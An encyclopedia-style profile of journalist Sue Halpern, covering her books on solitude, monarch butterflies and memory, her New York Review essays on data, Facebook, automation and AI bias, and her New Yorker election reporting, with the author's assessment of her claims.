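# Sue Halpern: journalist, author and critic of the technology industry

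## Education, teaching and books, 1985 to 2018

Sue Halpern is an American journalist and novelist who has written about artificial intelligence for The New York Review of Books and The New Yorker. The New York Review, which dates from 1963, publishes long essays on books, politics and science. Many are review-essays, which discuss several books or films together and use them to make an argument of their own. The New Yorker is a weekly of reporting, criticism and fiction, and Halpern was a staff writer there in 2023. Both magazines have a large general readership, so her work on AI reaches people who use the industry's products but don't build them.

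### From political theory to magazines

Halpern trained in political theory. In her own summary of her early career, which Van Nuys (2008) read out in *The Good News on Memory*, an episode of a psychology podcast, she studied at Yale, went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar and then earned a doctorate. Before finishing it, she worked at the Vera Institute of Justice in New York with young men just out of prison and mothers on welfare. *Sue Halpern*, the author page on the website of her publisher, Penguin Random House, dates the doctorate to 1985.

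That year she went to Columbia University's College of Physicians and Surgeons, where, according to Echoing Green's *Sue Halpern*, she taught case-based ethics and social medicine. Case-based ethics starts from particular patients and the decisions their doctors face, and only then works towards principles. She taught politics at Bryn Mawr College next, then left academia, moved to the Adirondack mountains and wrote full time. A university career would have kept her in one discipline, she told Van Nuys, and that didn't suit her. What she took from the dissertation was the ability to throw herself into a subject and learn it. Nobody, she said, asks a journalist, "Who are you to do that?" (One of her reviewers later did ask something close to it.)

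Echoing Green, a nonprofit that backs people starting social projects, made Halpern a fellow in 1995. She has also held a Guggenheim Fellowship, a grant for scholars and artists. With Robert Coles and Alex Harris, she helped start and edit *DoubleTake*, a documentary magazine. According to David Goodman, who interviewed her in 2023 for the Vermont news site VTDigger, she has also written columns for *Mother Jones*, *Ms.* and *Smithsonian*.

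### Solitude and butterflies

Her first book, *Migrations to Solitude* (1992), is a collection of reported essays about people who are alone, most of them not by choice. She visited Kentucky monks who use their voices only to sing, and an elderly couple living in the Adirondack woods without electricity or a telephone. She also wrote about a prisoner in the Louisiana State Penitentiary and a woman who had slept on park benches and in the subway. In an essay set in the intensive care unit of New York University Hospital, she argues for the right to die. Another essay is about the parents of Becky Bell, who died at 17 after a botched abortion. Indiana, where she lived, required a parent's permission for a legal abortion, and the Bells went on to campaign against such laws.

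*Examining the State of Isolation* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) called these pieces a potent kind of advocacy journalism and attributed their force to Halpern's use of names, faces and histories where another writer would give abstract arguments. It also judged that some of the essays had to be forced under the theme. That seems right, since a grieving couple who lobby in Washington are hardly solitary. *The Psychology of Solitude* (2011), a page of short notices on Hermitary, a website about hermits, treats the book's real subject as privacy, which most of the people in it have lost. That reading may explain the selection. The notice warns that readers hoping for praise of solitude will find the book "bleak and ironic".

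One essay, a profile of a man who sells advanced surveillance devices, now looks like an early sign of her later interests. She returned for decades to the question of who gets to watch whom, and with what equipment. The Los Angeles reviewer took the essay as light relief. Penguin Random House still describes the book as a response to "a society of data bases and car faxes".

*Four Wings and a Prayer* (2001) is about the migration of monarch butterflies. VOA's *The Mystery of the Monarch Butterfly* (2001) recounts that Halpern stood among the millions of monarchs that winter in Mexico during a family holiday there in the mid-1990s. The insects weigh less than a gram. Some fly nearly two thousand miles, from as far away as Minnesota or Quebec, to a few groves of oyamel pine about ten thousand feet up in the mountains west of Mexico City. None of them has made the trip before. The butterflies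 that leave Mexico in spring die on the way, and their descendants, three or four generations later, find the same groves in the fall. Nobody had yet explained how they do it when Halpern wrote the book.

Halpern reported *Four Wings and a Prayer* by accompanying people who study monarch butterflies. In Mexico she drove a truck into the mountains with the field biologist Bill Calvert and weighed butterflies with him by the roadside, according to Publishers Weekly, and at home she raised and tagged monarchs herself. She also went up in a glider, badly frightened, with the biologist David Gibo, who had learned to fly gliders to understand how monarchs ride rising columns of warm air. Kirkus Reviews observed that she "finds the experts and lets them tell the story", and found the result appealing. It also noted her restraint in telling readers plainly that the monarch was not endangered, even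 as she reported that logging was steadily shrinking its winter habitat.

Salon (2001) called the book a "splendid exercise in poetic journalism". The New York Review of Books (July 2001) praised the glider chapter and her account of how much has to go right for such a small animal to travel so far. Its only serious complaint was that she left several of the people she met sketchy, which it thought a pity because the subject attracts so many eccentric amateurs. A film version came out in late 2007 and received an Emmy nomination.

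By 2008 she had also published two novels, *The Book of Hard Things* and *Introducing Sasha Abramowitz*. Reviewers of her nonfiction sometimes mention that she is a novelist, usually to explain why her scenes are better than her summaries.

### The memory book

Of her books, *Can't Remember What I Forgot* (2008) bears most directly on her later writing about AI, because it is about an industry that promises more than its science can deliver. She had been interested in the subject for years. In 2002 she reviewed several books on Alzheimer's disease for The New York Review of Books, and the essay is a good example of how she weighs a claim.

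The claim was that a vaccine against Alzheimer's was close. The brains of people with the disease contain plaques, clumps made largely of a protein called beta-amyloid. Dale Schenk, a scientist at Elan Pharmaceuticals, reasoned that injecting a little beta-amyloid would lead the body to make antibodies to it, and that enough of them would cross into the brain to clear the plaques. The injections worked in mice, and in 2000 news organizations around the world reported this and that early trials had found the vaccine safe in people.

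Halpern pauses here to explain the limits of these findings. Researchers had altered the mice's genes so that they would grow plaques. "Safe" meant safe enough for further testing, and nobody had yet shown that the vaccine helped any patient. Researchers also didn't know whether plaques cause Alzheimer's or only result from it. She then reports that in January 2002 Elan quietly disclosed on its website that four people in the next round of trials had developed inflammation of the brain. Eleven more cases followed in February, out of about three hundred participants, and in March the company stopped the trials permanently.

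She said the popular books inspired by such hopes "consciously play to fear by trading on hope". She made fun of the jaunty tone of a manual of diet and mental exercises by Gary Small, a UCLA doctor, but told readers that its advice came from real science. She also pointed out that although educated people get Alzheimer's less often, schooling may not be what protects them. People who go to college tend to have had better food and more money, and perhaps nimbler brains to begin with.

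She became a research subject for the book. Her father had died with memory loss that his doctor could not identify, though the doctor didn't think it was Alzheimer's, so she had a personal stake in the results. She told Van Nuys that she searched the government's online register of clinical trials and the websites of research groups that interested her, applied, waited a couple of months, and told the scientists she was writing about them. She read about the research beforehand so that she wouldn't waste the conversations on basics.

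*Just Remember This* (Greenberg, 2008), a review published in The New York Review of Books that December, gives the fullest list of the tests and scans Halpern then underwent. (She also wrote for the magazine, so its praise may not be impartial.) She had two injections of radioactive material so that scanners could picture her brain at work. She took hours of paper-and-pencil tests of memory and spatial reasoning. In a "cognitive stress test" she learned and recalled new information inside an MRI machine while researchers watched which parts of her brain were working harder than normal. A team at UCLA used MRI and mathematics to "unfold" her hippocampus, which takes in new memories, and measured the thickness of its layers, because thinning in one region is an early sign of Alzheimer's.

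Halpern did well on every test, but this did little to calm her. Oddly, she scored above average on a visual memory test even though she gave up and pointed at random. She had seen three grey geometric patterns for about thirty seconds and then had to pick them out of nine, which all looked alike to her.

Scott Small, a neurologist at Columbia, guided her through all this. Researchers agreed that the hippocampus goes wrong in both Alzheimer's and ordinary ageing. Small reasoned that a disease and a normal process must be different things, so they ought to damage different parts of the hippocampus. To test this, he developed a way of scanning it region by region and combined the scans with microarrays, which measure how active genes are in a piece of tissue. Alzheimer's begins in the entorhinal cortex, but Small found that ordinary memory loss begins in the dentate gyrus and involves different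 molecules.

The book's most useful point for a frightened reader was that losing your keys at sixty need not be the first stage of dementia. Halpern supported this with work by Susan De Santi, a psychologist at New York University, who followed people with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that stops short of dementia. Of those who had trouble with both memory and some other ability, 71 percent went on to develop Alzheimer's, compared with 8 percent of those who had trouble only with memory.

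When Halpern asked scientists when their memory drugs would be ready, they nearly always said in five years, and she named a chapter "The Five Year Plan". "It doesn't matter what day you ask," she told Van Nuys, though she also acknowledged that scanning and genetics had improved, so the five-year estimate might finally be meaningful. A company co-founded by the Nobel laureate Eric Kandel had compounds that improved memory in old mice, but high doses seemed to harm the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. According to Publishers Weekly's notice of *Can't Remember What I Forgot*, Halpern wrote that many drug companies judge a remedy's success by how fast it sells.

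Reviewers disagree about the episode on Sention, a secretive start-up whose lead researchers included a Nobel-winning physicist. The company had what the book calls an "honest-to-God gold mine of a wonder drug", a derivative of amphetamine, but it went out of business. Greenberg cites the episode as part of a "knowing and trenchant" account of the race for a smart drug. Dunn (2008), in *Partial Recall*, thought Halpern had got carried away. She boasts of being the first writer let through the door, describes the science with excitement, and only afterwards reports the collapse. Both readings fit the facts. Halpern did tell readers how it ended, and many writers would have cut the embarrassing visit. But companies use exclusive access as a bargaining tool, and here it seems to have influenced her for a while.

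Halpern said a product has to pass a placebo-controlled, double-blind study, in which neither the subjects nor the people testing them know who is getting the real thing. "Testimonials, forget it," she told Van Nuys. Most memory software failed this standard because nobody had tested it. She made an exception for a program from Posit Science that trains users to hear very small differences between sounds, on the theory that older brains are bad at filtering out noise. Its developer had asked outside institutions, including the Mayo Clinic, to run a trial, and she reported that memory improved "by quite a lot". She had also sat in on classes at a retirement home in San Francisco and used the program herself, and she found it dull.

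That endorsement is a little hard to reconcile with the book. Dunn, summarizing it the same week, listed "$400 interactive computer software" among the things that peer-reviewed science had not yet shown to work. The most likely explanation is timing, since the trial results had come out only the previous fall. Still, Halpern was quicker to call the program "so effective" than her own rule would suggest. She was even less strict about food. According to Greenberg's summary, none of the candidate compounds, including blueberries and green tea, had been shown to work so far, yet Halpern told listeners to "go crazy" with both because it's hard to overdose on either. That is a sensible reason to feel safe eating them, but it isn't evidence that they help memory.

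She did think science had established that exercise helps the brain. Aerobic activity prompts it to grow new neurons and raises the level of a chemical that helps them connect. If a pill did that, she said, people would pay a great deal for it, and all they needed was their sneakers. The rest of the "good news" in her subtitle was mostly better diagnosis. She argued by analogy with cancer that finding a disease early gives you a better chance of treating it. Dunn objected that for Alzheimer's in 2008 there was no treatment to start early, so an early diagnosis gave patients little except time to plan. Halpern partly conceded this in her ending, writing that Small's laboratory had, "so far, in the clinic, not a lot to show for it".

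Dunn also found errors. Halpern described flavonoids, which are chemicals found in plants, as a class of plants. She wrote that only a few hundred families carry the presenilin genes, but everyone carries them, and those families have a rare mutation. She also treated Small's proposal that a single molecule might explain normal memory decline as a revolution, though biologists already took it for granted that one molecule can change how a brain behaves. These are the mistakes of an outsider who learned a field quickly, and they matter more than the complaints about pacing. They don't affect her main conclusions about the drug industry, which she reached by asking people what they had promised and checking whether they had delivered it.

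Other reviewers were much warmer. Greenberg called the book "a virtuosic work of journalistic synthesis", and Penguin Random House's *Can't Remember What I Forgot* page quotes starred reviews from *Booklist* and *Library Journal*, though publishers select favorable reviews. Halpern thought Small might win a Nobel Prize. He has since co-founded a biotechnology company, Retromer Therapeutics, and in July 2021 she joined him for a public conversation about his own book on forgetting (announced in Harvard Division of Science's *Harvard Science Book Talk*, 2021).

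Through the research she also met Skip Rizzo, who was building virtual-reality tools for psychology. In May 2008 The New Yorker published her long article on his use of a simulated Iraq to treat traumatized veterans.

### Middlebury, a therapy dog and libraries

By then Halpern was a scholar-in-residence at Middlebury College in Vermont, a post she still held in 2023. Ahead of the 2006 midterm elections, she had founded the Face of Democracy, a national program that taught high school students documentary journalism as a form of civic education. She later directed Middlebury's fellowship in narrative journalism, according to Dartmouth's *Sue Halpern*. She has also taught students at the college to tell stories in audio. *Sue Halpern* also lists her as a former editor of NYRB Lit, an electronic imprint of The New York Review's book-publishing arm.

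*A Dog Walks into a Nursing Home* (2013) came out of Halpern's volunteer work in Middlebury. She and her Labradoodle, Pransky, trained for months to qualify as a therapy-dog team, then visited a public nursing home there regularly on Tuesdays. Publishers Weekly (2013) sent a writer along on one visit. Halpern intersperses the visits with passages of ancient and modern philosophy and some history of how societies have cared for the old. Shelf Awareness' *A Dog Walks into a Nursing Home* (2013) found the mixture entertaining and often funny. Halpern had expected the place to be grim, but she writes that happiness was "the dominant emotion for both Pransky and me", a line quoted in Publishers Weekly's notice of *A Dog Walks into a Nursing Home*. The book became a best seller and is probably her most widely read among people who have never read her writing about software.

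Her seventh book, the novel *Summer Hours at the Robbers Library*, appeared in March 2018, and an eighth, *What We Leave Behind*, followed in 2025. A few weeks before the novel came out, she published an essay called "Libraries Are a Space Where Everyone Belongs" in *The Nation*, a left-wing political magazine. Its subheading, as shown on the magazine's *Sue Halpern* page, is "No wonder the Trump administration is gunning for them." Years earlier, she had helped to start the first public library in her Adirondack town. In 2023 she told Goodman that public libraries and public schools were the two parts of public life most central to preserving democracy, and that both were under attack.

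## Essays on technology in The New York Review of Books, 2011 to 2021

In *Mind Control & the Internet*, published in June 2011, Halpern reviewed a book by Michael Chorost, a writer who had gone deaf and regained some hearing through a cochlear implant. Chorost wanted everyone to have an internet-connected computer implanted in their head. Halpern thought he misunderstood what he would be connecting to. Google's algorithm, she wrote, works more like an editor than like the encyclopedia people treat it as. It ranks pages partly by how many links point to them, and since December 2009 it had also been tailoring results to the person searching.

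She took that last point from *The Filter Bubble* by Eli Pariser, who warned that people who keep hearing their own opinions lose the shared facts that democracy needs. Halpern supported this with a study of American attitudes to global warming. Between 2001 and 2010 the share of Republicans who said warming had begun fell from 49 to 29 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 60 to 70 percent. She wrote that it was as if the two groups were getting different messages, and "most likely they were". That is probably true, but Google can't have had much to do with it, because by her own account it started tailoring every search only at the very end of that decade.

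### From data to devices

By 2013 Halpern was writing about personal data. *Are We Puppets in a Wired World?* includes an estimate that a marketer could buy one user's data for about half a cent, while the average user was worth $1,200 a year to online advertising. Halpern thought this gap explained why companies offered email and photo sharing for free, as bait. She also wrote that police departments were using crime statistics and social media to decide where to patrol, and that half of all states used some kind of predictive analysis in parole decisions.

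In these essays Halpern first wrote about what is now called algorithmic bias, systematic unfairness in a system's results that often comes from the text, images or records used to train it. In 2013 she mostly blamed the programmers, writing that algorithms "reflect the biases of their creators". But she thought the deeper problem was that algorithms reduce things to what can be counted. Software was already scoring new songs by how closely they resembled old hits, and Amazon knew where Kindle readers gave up on a book. Halpern, who also knew e-books from the publisher's side as editor of NYRB Lit, feared that a culture run this way would have no room for anything odd or new.

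She was oddly trusting about what the machines could do. She called Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from people's searches, "very accurate", although in February of that year *Nature* had reported that the service badly overestimated the winter's peak. She also wrote that IBM's Watson computer diagnosed cancer more precisely than any doctor, but her only evidence was the number of documents and patient records it had taken in. She had been stricter in her memory book, where she refused to accept that a pill worked without a controlled trial.

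*The Creepy New Wave of the Internet*, published in The New York Review of Books in November 2014, is about household objects with sensors and an internet connection. Many of them were silly, like the tray that counts your eggs, but Halpern argued that the silliness hid how much the devices could reveal about their owners. A car that can remind you to buy dessert needs data on who you are and where you're going. It can pass that data on to advertisers, and the police can subpoena its logs. The devices were also easy to break into. Hewlett-Packard had tested ten popular ones and found 250 security flaws.

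In one of the books under review, the social theorist Jeremy Rifkin promised that all this efficiency would end capitalism and free people to make and share things. His model was Etsy, the online craft market. Halpern answered with figures from *Slate* showing that most Etsy sellers thought of their shop as a business, including 65 percent of those who had made less than $100 from it the year before.

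### Robots and driverless cars

The next spring, her main subject was the jobs that Rifkin was happy to see disappear. *How Robots & Algorithms Are Taking Over* (Halpern, 2015) began with a forecast by two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, that machines could take nearly half of all American jobs within twenty years. Halpern then went through the earlier false alarms, which writers on this subject often skip. Franklin Roosevelt warned in 1935 that the economy might never reabsorb displaced workers, but within a few years it had. Lyndon Johnson set up a commission on automation in 1964, and when it reported two years later the country was close to full employment.

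Halpern argued that this time would be different because of the speed of change, and this is the weakest part of the essay. Unemployment was below 6 percent when she wrote. She pointed out, fairly, that the figure leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. But her evidence that technology was to blame was largely that more than a third of the unemployed said so, and people who lose a job don't necessarily know why.

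She was more convincing about who gains from automation. She argued that replacing workers is the purpose of automation and what the buyer of the machine is paying for, so the savings go first to the machine's owner. In *The Glass Cage*, the book she was reviewing, Nicholas Carr added that automation also harms those who keep their jobs by eroding their skills, which he calls deskilling. Airline pilots had their hands on the controls for about three minutes of an average flight, and one study found that manual flying skills decay quickly without practice. Halpern admitted that flying had nevertheless become safer.

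The essay ends with an open letter from early 2015 in which Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers called for work on making AI safe and useful. "Our AI systems must do what we want them to do," the signers wrote. Halpern asked who this "we" was and answered that, as far as she could see, it was the engineers.

In November 2016, Halpern explained in The New York Review of Books how driverless cars learn. *Our Driverless Future* describes a car whose cameras, radar and lasers feed a computer that searches the data for statistical patterns and predicts what is likely to happen next. This is machine learning, in which developers have software find patterns in data instead of writing its rules by hand. Each car also learns from the others in its fleet, so the company with the most data has the cars that drive best. Halpern expected that company to be Google and its success to hurt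 taxi and truck drivers.

Her best observation there is that people tend to stop watching the road when their cars drive themselves some of the time. Joshua Brown died in May 2016 when his Tesla, on autopilot, failed to detect a white truck turning across its path in bright sun. When Virginia Tech put twelve people in partly automated cars on a track, seven of them watched a DVD during the drive, although the cars were not yet fit to drive without their attention.

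A month later, in *They Have, Right Now, Another You*, Halpern (2016) returned to personal data. Facebook was collecting ninety-eight data points on each user, including home value and interest in Ramadan. The blog Afflictor excerpted a passage in which she reports that an algorithm at the Psychometrics Centre classified her as a man based on her Facebook likes. It also counted her likes of *The New York Times* and the climate group 350.org as evidence that she was less interested in politics.

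### Privacy and Facebook

In *The Known Known* (The New York Review of Books, 27 September 2018), Halpern asked whether Americans had really stopped caring about privacy, as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had suggested in 2010. She reviewed four books and drew most of her history from Sarah Igo's *The Known Citizen*. People were broadcasting their private lives long before social media. In 1973 a public television series showed a California family's marriage falling apart over twelve episodes. But people had always resented intrusion they hadn't chosen. In 1890, in response to newspaper photographers, Louis Brandeis and Samuel Warren wrote the article that brought a right to privacy into American law.

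The law, in her account, is always chasing the last machine. When a court finally rules on a device, the police have often replaced it with something more invasive. She gives the example of face recognition: government databases already held images of more than half the population, and Axon, the largest American supplier of police body cameras, was considering adding face recognition to them. A long middle section follows the right to privacy into the Supreme Court's abortion decisions, and she notes that some feminists, Ruth Bader Ginsburg among them, had wanted to rest abortion rights on equality instead. (The Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022.)

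Halpern is blunt about the companies: "Money trumps privacy, not because consumers want that". Weeks before a strict European privacy law took effect, Facebook moved 1.5 billion user profiles from Ireland to California, out of the law's reach. She was harder on the companies here than in 2013, when she wrote that users had "happily and willingly" helped to build the surveillance system. In 2015 she had told her readers that they were on their own. This time she doubted that Congress would act, but she ended with some hope, because Vermont, California and Colorado had just passed laws on personal data and two thirds of Americans wanted stricter rules.

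The hope had faded by the time she wrote *Apologize Later*, a January 2019 review of two documentaries about Facebook. The first, *The Cleaners*, follows workers in Manila who decide which posts to delete. One worker looked at 25,000 items a day, many showing beheadings, suicides and child abuse, and could make three mistakes a month before losing the job. The rules were vague and rigid. Moderators deleted the famous photograph of a girl fleeing napalm in Vietnam because she was naked.

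The title comes from Zuckerberg, who says in the second film that it's more useful to make things happen and "apologize later". Halpern traces the apologies to Facebook's business model, concluding that false and hateful material "was not a glitch in the business plan—it was the plan". Facebook sells advertising, so it needs people to keep coming back, and they come back for lurid and divisive posts. In the United States it could publish first because of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post.

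That goes too far, because she doesn't show that anyone at Facebook set out to spread hatred. She does show that the company chased growth and ignored warnings, including more than two hundred papers and reports on online manipulation from the Pentagon's research agency between 2012 and 2015. She is also careless in saying that people had used the site to abet genocide in Myanmar, India and Sri Lanka. United Nations investigators had used the word "genocide" about Myanmar, but the violence in India and Sri Lanka consisted of mob killings and riots.

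But her main objection holds up. When Facebook promised to use more AI to find violent posts in Myanmar, she pointed out that such a system reacts only after a post has appeared. She was just as unimpressed by the company's promises to lawmakers. Zuckerberg told the Senate he would support a bill on political advertising while Facebook lobbied to defeat it.

### *The Human Costs of AI*

In October 2021 Halpern brought most of these subjects together in *The Human Costs of AI*, a long essay in The New York Review of Books that reviews Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, Simon Chesterman's *We, the Robots?*, Kevin Roose's *Futureproof* and Erik J. Larson's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. She opens with the 2015 letter again. By then more than eight thousand people had signed it, including researchers at the surveillance company Palantir and the heads of a robotics firm that boasted of halving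 its clients' labor hours. If AI must do what "we" want, she says, readers should consider what these signatories want.

Halpern starts with the lithium mine in Nevada that opens Crawford's book. Rechargeable batteries need lithium, and the digital economy needs batteries. "The cloud" is a soothing name for buildings that cover hundreds of thousands of acres, usually where electricity is cheap. One study estimated that computing could produce 14 percent of all greenhouse emissions by 2040 if nobody restrains it. Halpern adds that training a single language system emits about five times as much carbon as an average American car does in its lifetime.

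Next comes the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, is a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It had learned from something like 570 gigabytes of it. Systems of this kind also learn from whatever researchers find lying around online, including the emails that investigators seized from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Crawford's point, which Halpern calls crucial, is that no such collection is neutral. People write differently in a manual and in a message to a colleague, and the model takes on the habits of its sources. Halpern asked GPT-3 for an essay called "The Future of Humanity" and judged the result "vacuous". (In 2023 she would write about its descendant ChatGPT for The New Yorker.)

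Her account of bias now gives the data much more weight than it did in 2013. Amazon built a tool to score job applicants and trained it on ten years of résumés, nearly all from men. According to Halpern, it then recommended only men. Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, made the slightly weaker claim that the tool marked applicants down for the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". A study of three face-analysis systems found that they got the gender of white men wrong about 1 percent of the time. For darker-skinned women the error rate was nearly 35 percent in two of the systems and 21 percent in the third.

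Then she turns to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly matched his driver's license photo to grainy pictures of a man stealing nearly $4,000 of goods from a store. The police had no physical evidence. Halpern passes over the difference between the study, which involved guessing whether a face is male or female, and the arrest, which involved deciding whose face it was. She could have connected the two by citing a 2019 report from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, which found that many face-matching programs also produce more false matches for Black and Asian faces.

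She argues that using bad data in policing produces more of it. A program sends officers to the neighborhoods with the most recorded crime, they make more arrests there for minor offenses, and the arrests go back into the records. A judge may then use risk-assessment software that scores a defendant by what similar people have done, so defendants can spend more time in jail because of where they live. In a Canadian study that Chesterman cites, lawyers and judges didn't think these tools were especially reliable but liked them anyway, partly because they could blame the software if a decision turned out badly.

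A short, skeptical passage discusses emotion recognition. Companies such as Affectiva sell software that claims to read feelings from tiny facial movements, and airports, universities and employers have embraced the idea. It depends on the assumptions that people everywhere show the same feelings in the same way and that a computer can turn those expressions into numbers. A University of Maryland study found that such software was more likely to label Black faces as angry.

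The last harm is to workers. Like the moderators in Manila, people who label images and tag sound clips for pennies a task work behind systems that look automatic. Halpern also repeats a forecast that automation will eliminate 20 million jobs by 2030. Roose, the most cheerful of the four writers, expects new occupations to appear, but she gives him little space apart from the story of Pepper, a humanoid robot that performed so poorly as a priest and a nursing-home attendant that its maker stopped producing it. She gives even less space to Chesterman, whose book is about regulation. The essay proposes no rules, and she returned to that question only in *The Coming Tech Autocracy* (2024).

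The danger, Halpern concludes, is that people who admire machines too much will "voluntarily cede the very essence of ourselves", including curiosity, compassion and autonomy, to a narrow idea of what counts. She thinks people are wrong to fear instead that machines will become smarter than their makers.

### The five cars

The comparison with five cars comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. They put the lifetime emissions of an average American car, including fuel, at 126,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. Their figure of about 626,000 pounds, five times as much, was for neural architecture search, an unusual procedure in which a computer tries thousands of designs for a model to find a better one. They gave a figure of 192 pounds for training one ordinary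 model of the same family. Halpern was therefore wrong to present the larger figure as the emissions from building and training "a single" language system, a mistake many other journalists also made.

The larger number was also too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, published in April 2021 by David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, calculated that the estimate was 88 times too large. The paper appeared six months before Halpern's essay. Strubell's team had assumed that the search used ordinary hardware in an average data center and full-sized models, when Google had used small ones. Dividing the estimate by 88 leaves roughly one-eighteenth of a car's lifetime emissions. Google had an interest in a lower figure, but it also had the records, which the Amherst researchers didn't.

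Yet the same paper by Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 metric tons of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as ten cars emit over their lifetimes. Halpern's worry was reasonable, but she chose the wrong example, and a better one appears a few paragraphs later in her essay.

### Can machines change subjects?

Halpern's other testable claim is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that matches human ability across most kinds of intellectual work. She called it "thus far, the stuff of science fiction". Following Larson, she argued that machine learning could never achieve it, because people know things through bodies, culture and experience, and a dataset is limited by definition. Her evidence was that machines "can't jump domains". For example, Aiva, a program that composes music, can't drive, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players of Go,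 can't play chess.

Both examples were true, but even in 2021 they were the wrong ones to generalize from, because engineers had built each program for a single job. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples. Halpern had used GPT-3 herself, and she judged it on its prose.

The evidence since then is much stronger, and some of it comes from a test devised by François Chollet, a French machine-learning researcher. Halpern quotes him in her essay in support of the view that a brain is only one piece of a larger system of body, environment and culture. Each of his ARC puzzles shows a few examples of colored grids changing according to an unstated rule, which the solver must then apply to a new grid. The rules are unfamiliar, so remembering the training data doesn't help much. When Chollet and colleagues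 introduced the second version, *ARC-AGI-2*, in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent. That December, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported a score a little above 50 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and later models have scored higher.

Researchers have also adapted models of language and images to control robot arms. *RT-2* (Google DeepMind, July 2023) describes a model trained on text and pictures from the web and then on recordings of a robot at work. The robot could then handle objects that weren't in those recordings. It learned no new movements from the web data, only new uses for the ones it had practiced. But the model did apply what it had learned from web pages to moving an arm, and Halpern had said machines couldn't carry knowledge from one domain into another.

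This overturns her claim about domains, which was the main support she offered for Larson's view that machine learning can't lead to general intelligence. It doesn't settle whether AGI has arrived, since grid puzzles and robot arms fall far short of most intellectual work. But "science fiction" is no longer a reasonable description, and she was wrong to tell readers they could set aside the danger of machines outsmarting people.

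Halpern's warning about ceding judgment to machines still holds because it concerns how people behave and doesn't depend on the machines performing badly. The Detroit police trusted a bad match, and the Canadian judges and lawyers favored software they didn't find especially reliable because it protected them from blame. Seven people in Virginia watched a film in a car that couldn't yet drive itself. If people defer this readily to weak systems, they will probably defer more to strong ones and find it easier to justify.

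Better systems make the warning harder to apply, because it may be sensible to hand a decision to a system that decides well. Halpern had partly answered this point in 2013, when she acknowledged that a machine's decisions may be "correct generally and wrong in the particular". Her example was a prisoner whom the software wrongly predicts will commit another crime. That prisoner has "little recourse", she wrote. A more accurate program would leave fewer people in that position, but it would not give them anyone to argue with.

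## Reporting on AI and elections for The New Yorker, to 2023

Halpern was writing for The New Yorker by 19 May 2008, when it published "Virtual Iraq", her article on treating traumatized veterans with a simulation of the war. She visited the University of Southern California institute behind the treatment and several places testing it, according to USC ICT's *ICT's PTSD Treatment Featured in the New Yorker* (2008). She reported that early results were encouraging and that soldiers might find the simulation less stigmatizing than talking to a therapist. A blogger replied in *Virtual problems* (2008) that such an efficient cure for the wounds of war sounded like a reason to continue the war.

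It's less clear when she joined the staff. The notice for The New Yorker's podcast episode *Is the U.S. Voting System—and Voters' Personal Information—Secure?* (2018) describes her only as someone who "reports on election security". The notice for The New Yorker's *The Vulnerabilities of our Voting Machines, and How to Secure Them* (2022) calls her a staff writer, as does *Will your vote count?*, an undated notice for Goodman's interview show, The Vermont Conversation, from before a presidential election, probably that of 2020. None gives a starting date. The 2018 notice doesn't prove that she was still a freelance, because the magazine also left out her title in November 2022, when she certainly had it. She has since left the staff, and an author note on the audiobook app ElevenReader calls her a former staff writer.

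### Voting machines and the people who distrust them

Before she wrote about AI, Halpern's main subject at the magazine was elections. In the 2018 episode she talked to Logan Lamb, a researcher who had found a huge amount of data from Georgia's election system unprotected on the internet, including officials' passwords and voters' names and addresses. Russian hackers were probing the system in the same period. Georgia was then one of the states whose voting machines kept no paper record, so officials would have had nothing to check the machines against, and a suspected hack would have been almost impossible to prove.

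An attacker could stop people from voting by deleting or altering names in the voter database, without tampering with any votes. Susan Greenhalgh of the National Election Defense Coalition, an advocacy group, told Halpern that some states resisted federal help although they were badly equipped to handle such attacks on their own.

Halpern had spent years explaining that voting machines could be rigged, which became an awkward subject for a reporter after 2020, when Donald Trump's supporters were saying that it had happened. In October 2022 she interviewed J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who had found flaws that would let almost anyone install malicious software and change votes. He argued that officials must fix such flaws whatever conspiracy theorists make of them. That seems right. A flaw doesn't prove that anyone has exploited it, but leaving it unfixed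 makes the next accusation of fraud harder to disprove.

Halpern also wrote about people who believed that the 2020 election had been stolen. In September 2022 she published "The Election Official Who Tried to Prove 'Stop the Steal'", about Tina Peters, a county clerk in Colorado whom a group of conspiracy theorists enlisted to find evidence that the vote was rigged. "Behind the Campaign to Put Election Deniers in Charge of Elections", published the same month, describes a far-right coalition's attempt to win the office of secretary of state, which runs elections in most states. Nearly four hundred election deniers ran for various offices that November, and the best known of them lost. Halpern discussed the results in The New Yorker's *Are We In Denial About the End of Election Denialism?* (2022). According to its description, these candidates conceded willingly, but Kari Lake, who lost the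 race for governor of Arizona, never conceded.

By April 2023 Halpern was worried about a bill in Vermont, her own state, that would allow some voting over the internet. The state's House had passed it with the support of the secretary of state's office. She told Goodman that "every computer science expert who has looked into internet voting is against it". That overstates the opposition, since computer scientists designed the system that Estonians have used to vote online since 2005. But most American specialists do oppose internet voting, and in 2018 the National Academies of Sciences advised against sending marked ballots over the internet.

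Halpern also wrote about the forty-year effort to ban abortion pills, returning to the fight over abortion that she had first described in 1992 through the parents of Becky Bell. She reported on rural broadband from McKee, Kentucky, a town of about 1,200 people in one of the poorest counties in the country. The head of the local telephone cooperative had set out to run fiber-optic cable to every home and business in two counties, and customers could get a gigabit per second. In "How the Biden Administration Can Expand Rural Broadband", she explained that companies have little reason to wire places where few people live. In an article on the data firms that work for political campaigns, she argued that campaigns undermine free and fair elections when they collect everything they can about voters and use it to manipulate them.

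### What OpenAI would not disclose

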